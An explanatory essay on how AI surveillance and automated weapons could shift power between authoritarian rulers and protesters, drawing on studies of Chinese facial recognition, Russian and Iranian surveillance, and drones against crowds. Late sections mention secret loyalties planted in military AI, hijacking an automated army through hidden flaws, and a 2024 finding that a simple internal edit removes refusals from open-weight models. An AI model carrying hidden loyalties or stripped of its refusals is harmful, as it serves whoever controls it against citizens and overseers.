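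Machine-written comments also distort people's beliefs about how many others oppose the government, without frightening anyone. Suppose a forum has 100 real comments, 60 of them hostile to the government. If the government adds 200 friendly comments written by software, the hostile share falls to 20 per cent. Readers may suspect that many comments are fake, but unless they know how many, they can't work out the real share. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government was already fabricating about 448 million social media posts a year, written by people and mostly meant as cheerful distraction. Language models make this much cheaper. However, nobody has yet shown that such posts keep people from protesting, and it is still hard to fake a street crowd to people standing near it.

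### Facial recognition and unrest in China

As with shutdowns and arrests, the effect of surveillance technology is hard to measure because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local security agencies in China bought more facial recognition after a quarter with more unrest.

To get around the problem, the economists used weather to predict unrest. Their data cover more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from news reports, and about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition firms. They used a statistical procedure to select the weather conditions that best predicted local unrest, often in combination with unrest elsewhere in the country on the same day. They then checked whether these conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

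A substantial increase in past purchases of facial recognition (one standard deviation) cut the effect of the weather on protests by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, while cameras alone had no detectable effect. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools also made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern local governments.

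Police chose what to buy, though they couldn't control the weather, and those who bought more may also have changed their methods in ways the data don't record. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, and in two of the four versions it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. It is also unclear from the data whether people stayed at home out of fear or because police had already detained those who would have started the unrest. Beraja and colleagues say they don't believe China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least not yet.

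These were local episodes, and no one has measured the effect on a mass uprising. If facial recognition cut the chance of a mass turnout by a quarter in the first version of the invented country, from 5 to 3.75 per cent, the chance of a successful revolt would fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent. The ruler would be safer but would still depend on his soldiers' loyalty.

The effect may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that digital surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. If the same is true of protest, cameras will keep deterring people only if the police regularly act on the footage.

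### Arrests in place of welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, distinguishes two information problems. Citizens don't know each other's views (the horizontal problem), and the ruler doesn't know the citizens' views (the vertical problem). According to Xu, a ruler who can't tell radicals from moderates has to spend money on welfare and public services for everyone to give moderates less reason to join a protest. Once he can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper.

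Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations, and its second added street cameras. Counties completed the systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without them.

After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts was 4 to 12 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. After the second, the number of political prisoners detained each year nearly doubled in the pilot counties, an increase of only about one prisoner per county every ten years. Welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county in counties that had completed the first phase.

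The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on welfare. In the second phase, the pilot counties did worse on hospital beds and harvests, but their numbers of welfare centres and pupils hardly changed, and many things besides government support affect a harvest. Xu used a ministry commendation, given to about 40 prefectures, to identify the counties that had completed the first phase. Police in those counties may have been unusually energetic and well funded anyway, although Xu's attempts to match the counties with similar ones gave results in the same direction.

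By 2017, pilot counties were no longer detaining more people than other counties. Xu suggests that the police had already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but has no data to test either idea.

If rulers do replace welfare with arrests, surveillance could make people angrier while making it harder for them to act. Open opposition would shrink while hidden opposition grew. The ruler would then be in more danger than before if the surveillance failed.

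### What only the ruler knows

In Kuran's account, preference falsification deceives the ruler as well as the citizens. Surveillance can inform the ruler while the citizens stay deceived. Suppose software reads enough private messages to estimate that 70 per cent of the country wants the ruler gone, while most citizens believe the figure is 20 per cent. The ruler can use the estimate to decide whom to arrest and where to send police. If he published it, the size of the opposition would become common knowledge.

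A surveillance system's estimate of public hostility protects the ruler only while it stays secret, but the analysts who run the software can see it. An analyst who sees that most of the country is hostile may start to doubt that the ruler will survive, just as a soldier might. The ruler might let each office see only its own district, but then fewer people could warn him of a national movement.

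New technology also helps citizens, so it isn't obvious which side gains more. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model both effects, with an opposition that tries to mobilise and a government that tries to stop it. They conclude that technological progress may strengthen authoritarian rule.

Technology that makes protests easier to organise can end up making them less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. A ruler would lose 5 from a protest. A surveillance programme costs 1 and stops four out of five planned protests. If organisers have a 20 per cent chance of getting a protest started, the ruler expects to lose 1 without the programme and 1.2 with it, including its price, so he doesn't buy it. Then a new messaging app raises the organisers' chance to 40 per cent. He now expects to lose 2 without the programme and 1.4 with it,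 so he buys it. The chance of a protest falls to 8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before the app existed.

This result depends on the programme's price and effectiveness. If the programme stopped only one planned protest in five, the ruler wouldn't buy it in either case, and the app would double the chance of a protest.

### Recent use in Russia, Iran and China

In Moscow, a system called Sfera compares faces in the metro with police lists. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and reported in 2023 that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. Police have also used it to stop known activists on days when they expected protests, much as the Chinese police detain dissidents around anniversaries. Since September 2025, Russia has required new phones sold there to come with Max, a state-backed messaging app. Critics fear that it gives the security services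 easy access to users' messages.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 that the authorities were using drones and facial recognition to enforce headscarf rules. The authorities had also given police and approved members of the public an app for reporting women who broke the rules in cars.

In 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that had asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance proposals and appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of movements by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The requests are evidence that some officials wanted such tools, but not that anyone built them.

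In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including Sfera, a Chinese policing platform and an American network of licence-plate readers. They say that using ordinary administrative records for policing and political punishment is one feature that helps such systems serve authoritarian ends. With these records, a government can learn a lot about people who have never said anything political.

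Automated surveillance has not made mass protest impossible. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in the city of Urumqi, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, although China probably had more surveillance cameras than any other country. Police later called or visited many of the protesters, apparently after tracing their phones. But the protests had no central organisers whom police could have found by ranking people, and everyone had lived through the same lockdowns. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within two weeks, partly for reasons unrelated to the protests. In Iran, years of surveillance did not stop crowds from forming in January 2026, and the government had to use guns against them.

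### Learning from frightened people

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can seriously weaken autocracies by confirming rulers' own illusions. They were replying to a common view, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari put forward in 2018, that AI favours dictatorship because it lets one government process everybody's data. Farrell (2023) says in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that he helped write the reply because this argument annoyed him.

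Preference falsification can make automated surveillance less accurate. Suppose people praise a new tax online because they are afraid to criticise it. Software trained on their posts will rate the tax as popular, and the ruler will raise it. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the more a government represses people, the less they reveal, and the less accurate the systems trained on their data become. He calls this the digital dictator's dilemma. Police records can also mislead, because software trained on past arrests will flag people like those the police used to arrest, who may have little in common with the next organiser.

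These objections apply mainly to software that judges opinions. People can lie about their opinions much more easily than they can disguise their faces or go somewhere without their phones. The strongest measured effect, in the study by Beraja and colleagues, comes from software that recognises people. A ruler could therefore badly misjudge the public mood and still know who attended a protest.

Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers have to choose how suspicious a person must look before the police act. Suppose a city has a million adults, 1,000 of whom would help organise a revolt. With a low cut-off, the software finds 900 of them but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else, so more than nine in ten of the roughly 10,900 people on its list are harmless. With a high cut-off, it flags only about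 500 harmless people, but it finds 500 organisers and misses the other 500.

Arresting thousands of harmless people may anger their families and lower the threshold for joining a protest, while the organisers who were missed are free to start one. The essay argues that this is why China has swung between tightening control and abruptly loosening it. A ruler can reduce the problem by watching the people on the list without arresting them, which costs him less now that software can do most of the watching.

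### Citizens' own use of AI

Citizens can use AI to do some of an organiser's work without exposing anybody. After Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, journalists used computer-generated presenters to read the news so that the police could not identify them by their faces. Some of Nepal's protesters in 2025 said they had used chatbots and AI video tools to make clips about politicians' children. A chatbot can also draft a leaflet, translate it or explain how to encrypt a message. When a movement's experienced organisers are in prison, this help could make it easier for beginners to replace them.

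In 2020, a Belarusian technologist published a video in which software appeared to reveal the faces of masked riot police. If such software works, it makes obeying orders riskier for an officer, who may have to answer to a new government or to his neighbours.

These uses help most with preparation, since anyone who joins a march still has to appear in front of the cameras. Asking a chatbot for help can also be dangerous, because the company that runs it may keep a record of the conversation and a government may be able to demand that record. The evidence so far consists of examples like these and includes no estimate of whether AI has increased turnout anywhere.

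### Who makes the arrest

People still have to act on the alerts that surveillance software produces. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the Golden Shield system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop him. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes Chinese police robots that recognise a wanted person and follow him until the police arrive. With the low cut-off in the example, sending two officers to each person on the list would take almost 22,000 individual visits.

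Much surveillance also still depends on people. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how China has merged digital technology with grassroots organisations. Neighbourhood workers can knock on a door and notice a visitor whom a street camera may miss.

Automated surveillance seems to require fewer police officers, and different ones. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of those they hired had desk jobs. The economists measured new hiring, so the total number of officers may not have fallen. Tokson predicts that the trend will go much further, until a small group can control a whole area with few human allies.

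The risk that a ruler's agents will refuse orders depends on the kind of work they do as well as how many of them there are. An analyst who marks a face on a screen may never learn what happened to the person, so he has even less reason to refuse than the officer who makes the arrest. Xu expects surveillance to make dictators less dependent on soldiers, and so less likely to lose power to them. That is plausible as long as no crowd forms. If one does, a police force that has replaced patrol officers with analysts may have fewer people to send against it, and the ruler may need the army more than before.

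## Automated force and its effect on refusal

A ruler who is short of police to send against a crowd might one day send machines. Several writers fear that this would free him from the risk that his soldiers refuse to shoot. Their argument has three premises:

- Some revolts have succeeded because soldiers or police refused to put them down.
- Machines carry out the orders of whoever controls them.
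- Machines can replace enough soldiers and police to defeat a crowd.

If all three are true, a refusal by his enforcers can no longer bring down a ruler who has enough machines. A crowd could then win only in other ways, for example if he decides not to use force, as in Mongolia, or if a strike ruins him.

### Who makes the argument

Human Rights Watch raised this concern early in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which warned that dictators could use emotionless robots against their own people without fearing that their troops would turn on them. In an article a few days later, Human Rights Watch (2012) recalled leaders who had failed to take or keep power because their troops would not fire, including the communist plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup.

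*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that states serve people's interests largely because they need people to run them. A government that harms its soldiers, or the communities they come from, risks being overthrown by those soldiers or abandoned to its enemies. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders, and automation would weaken both of these restraints on the government.

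The change might also be permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators now depend on a coalition of supporters who may desert them. A regime with automated forces could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep reinstalling it, so its enforcers would never become less loyal.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry mainly about coups, including in democracies. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that a leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems loyal to him could replace them. They also warn that a developer or an insider could build secret loyalties into systems that an army believes it controls.

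All these writers reason from how rulers have depended on people in the past, because no ruler has yet had an automated army.

The historical record supports their premise about refusal, most clearly in Tunisia and Bangladesh. But an obedient army doesn't always save a ruler. In the 40 uprisings that Croissant and colleagues studied, 12 of the 19 leaders whose armies cracked down still lost office within a year. Machines might protect a ruler better than those armies did, because some of the armies obeyed at first and then stopped, as in Venezuela in 1958, and machines would not stop obeying after a week of killing.

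### What police and armies use against crowds

As of October 2026, there is no documented case of autonomous weapons putting down a mass protest. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets using its sensors, without a person approving each attack. The machines that police and soldiers have used against crowds are mostly remote-controlled and carry tear gas or other weapons meant to be less lethal than bullets.

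In 2018, Israeli drones dropped tear gas on Palestinians protesting at Gaza's border fence. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Israel had installed robotic turrets at two places in the West Bank. The turrets could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters. Software helped track targets, but soldiers controlled the guns. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on marching farmers, some of whom flew kites to tangle the propellers. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) reports that authorities in France, Hong Kong and the occupied Palestinian territory have used drones to record protesters.

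*War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes an assault near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which dozens of ground vehicles and drones overran Russian positions with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Soldiers piloted them remotely. According to Severini, both sides have also used fully autonomous drones, which have killed soldiers.

The weapons exist, and some rulers could probably use them against crowds. Iran makes large numbers of attack drones, yet in January 2026 it relied mainly on men with shotguns, rifles and machine guns. It presumably had little reason to try anything else while those men obeyed.

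Law is unlikely to stop a ruler willing to use machine guns on protesters. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly, but it cannot enforce this. At least 129 countries support negotiating a treaty on such weapons, according to Human Rights Watch.

### Killing people and governing them

A drone can kill a protester, but it can't search his flat or put him in a cell. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) described robots that could restrain people or take prisoners as a remote prospect. Robots have improved a great deal since then, but human officers still make arrests.

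MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the world made perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and that the best cost about $100,000 each. At that rate and price, replacing Hong Kong's police force of around 30,000 one for one would take three years of world production and cost $3 billion. They expect output to grow very quickly and prices to fall once AI speeds up research, so these figures may soon be out of date. Small drones are already much cheaper, and Ukraine makes millions of them a year.

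Rulers may therefore be able to automate killing long before they can automate arrests. A ruler with only killing machines could either ignore a crowd or massacre it. Haiti gives some idea of the limits of killing by machine. Its security forces began using explosive drones against gangs in March 2025 and killed hundreds of people within a year, but gangs still held most of the capital. However, protesters are easier to dislodge than armed gangs, and a ruler may only need to clear a square for one night.

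The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, posted on an online forum, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that humans would balk at. It compares them to police an empire recruits from a different ethnic group so that they feel little sympathy for the people they control. One reader replied that no practical number of robots could protect a country's mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel those people. How much this limits a ruler depends on how many people he is willing to kill and how much he needs the work of the rest.

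### The people who remain

An automated force still needs people to give the orders, install the software, and charge and repair the machines. In the near future, it will also need people to fly many of them. Severini therefore goes too far in writing that draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny are "solved problems when robots predominate".

This smaller group's power to stop a crackdown depends on how easily the ruler can replace its members. Suppose a crackdown needs 600 of 1,000 soldiers, and each has an even chance of obeying, whatever the others do. About 500 will obey, so the crackdown will almost certainly fail. If the crackdown instead needs only ten drone operators, and all 1,000 soldiers can fly the drones, the ruler will easily find ten who obey. But if only ten people can fly them, the chance that all ten obey is about one in a thousand. Even if each were 90 per cent likely to obey,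 the chance would be only about 35 per cent, so the ruler has good reason to train more operators than he needs.

A small group is also cheap to keep loyal. The soldier who stood to gain 3 from obeying if the ruler survived, and 2 from refusing if the ruler fell, obeyed as long as he thought the ruler's chance of survival was above 40 per cent. If the ruler triples the reward for obedience to 9, that threshold drops to about 18 per cent. Many rulers could afford this increase for 100 operators, but few could afford it for 100,000 soldiers.

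Drone operators work far from the crowd, so protesters can't hand them flowers or appeal to them face to face. They also have fewer ways to shirk. A policeman can arrive late or aim high, but a drone's software can record that its operator had a target and didn't fire. Distance doesn't remove conscience altogether, as American drone crews have reported distress at watching the people they killed. Technicians may find it easier than operators to refuse quietly, because a sabotaged software update can look like an honest mistake.

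The companies that supply the machines can refuse as well. Severini argues that robotic warfare moves power from citizens to firms, and cites Elon Musk's refusal to let Ukraine use his Starlink satellite network in waters off Crimea. A ruler might nationalise such a firm, but Severini thinks its engineers would then leave and the firm would lose its ability to innovate.

A machine that doesn't refuse orders may also obey the wrong person. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that plotters or foreign enemies could take over an automated army through a cyberattack or a hidden flaw. A ruler usually loses only some units in a mutiny, but someone who gained access to the army's software could take control of every unit at once.

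### AI systems that refuse orders

Developers could also design AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Human Rights Watch objected in 2012 that unscrupulous governments could switch off such ethical constraints.

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document describing how it wants them to behave. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Its reasoning, which is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, is that seizing power has traditionally required the cooperation of many people, and replacing them with AI could remove that check.

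The constitution describes what Anthropic aims for in training, so it can't guarantee what a model will do. It covers only the company's mainline, general-access models, and says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A model can refuse to attack peaceful protesters only if it can tell that they are peaceful. Iran's government called the people it killed in January terrorists, and a commander could describe protesters to a model in the same way.

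If refusals by AI models worked, they could be more effective than refusals by soldiers. If ten human units each have an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, all ten will refuse only about 11 per cent of the time. Ten units controlled by the same AI model are likely to make the same choice in the same situation, so the chance that all refuse could be close to 80 per cent. Refusal also would not depend on guessing what other units will do. However, a ruler can test a model on thousands of simulated protests before buying it and reject it if it refuses, which the Tsar could not do with the Petrograd garrison.

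Armies may not want to buy weapons that can refuse orders. In early 2026, the US Department of War wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court. According to Severini, the military still kept using Claude during its strikes on Iran.

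The dispute shows that a powerful customer objects to limits set by its supplier but may keep using the product anyway. However, it was about contract terms, not a weapon that had refused an order.

A robot that obeys every order would also obey an officer staging a coup, so a parliament or a cautious general might insist on robots that refuse illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that military AI be built to follow the law. A ruler who intends to stay in power by force would want the opposite, so the safeguard has to be in place before he controls what the army buys. Even then, he might build his own system from a model that anyone can download and modify. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a fairly simple change to the inner workings of such models could largely stop them from refusing harmful requests.

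### When no turnout is large enough

In the global game, a regime falls if the share of citizens who attack it exceeds its strength, θ. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the cost of attacking is 0.7. A crowd of 60 per cent would defeat the regime, but it survives because people stay home. Citizens could therefore bring it down if they had a trusted way to coordinate. If automated weapons raise θ to 1.1, the regime survives even if everyone attacks, so coordinating through a messaging app or a well-known anniversary would only put more people in danger.

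Nobody has measured θ for a real regime, so we can't say how many machines this would take. A ruler may also become weaker while replacing soldiers with machines. In the earlier example from Tyson and Smith's model, which includes soldiers and other supporters, a regime falls if its strength apart from these supporters is below 0.1, so one with a strength of 0.15 survives. If the ruler dismisses most of his soldiers and λ, the importance of his supporters, falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the critical strength rises to 0.26. This regime then falls unless the new machines add more than 0.11 to its strength.

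The remaining soldiers might refuse orders before drones replace them, because a soldier who expects to be out of a job next year has less to lose by disobeying this year. A ruler might respond by automating quickly or secretly, or by promising generous pensions.

### Strikes without leverage

A ruler whom no crowd can defeat may still need people to work. The ruler in the earlier example took in $100 million a month and spent $80 million on soldiers, police and officials. A general strike halved his income, and his reserves ran out after three months.

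Suppose automated mines and ports bring in $60 million a month whether or not anyone goes to work. A strike that halves the other $40 million of his monthly income leaves the ruler with $80 million, enough to pay everyone indefinitely. He could also save money by replacing some of the people he pays with machines.

Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage as AI gives employers an alternative to human workers. They compare the likely result to the situation in states funded by oil, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Most countries are still far from that situation. In the United States, workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, a rough sign of how much the economy still depends on them.

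Automation could also give a few workers more leverage. If drones, mines and data centres all run on electricity, a strike by power station engineers might do more damage than a general strike does now. But a few hundred engineers are easier to guard, bribe or replace than millions of workers.

### What automation changes first and most

Automation has first affected citizens' ability to coordinate. Police already use facial recognition to find protesters, and the Chinese data suggest that this reduces unrest. Automated weapons have not yet been used against a mass protest.

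In the invented country, cutting the chance of either turnout or refusal by a quarter cuts the chance of success by a quarter, so surveillance and automated force differ mainly in how far they could lower those chances. Surveillance probably can't reduce the chance of turnout to zero, since people who share a grievance can take to the streets without organisers, as they did in China in 2022. Automated force could come closer to eliminating refusal, although the ruler would also have to secure his operators, suppliers and software. If refusal were eliminated, a revolt in the invented country would have no chance, however many people came out.

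Automated force could also reduce turnout, since people may stay at home if they expect machines to shoot them. The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted by Human Rights Watch, argues that a tyrant could stay in power by threatening automated violence and rarely or never using it. Researchers would then have few or no crackdowns to record, and could easily mistake the lack of protest for a failure to coordinate.
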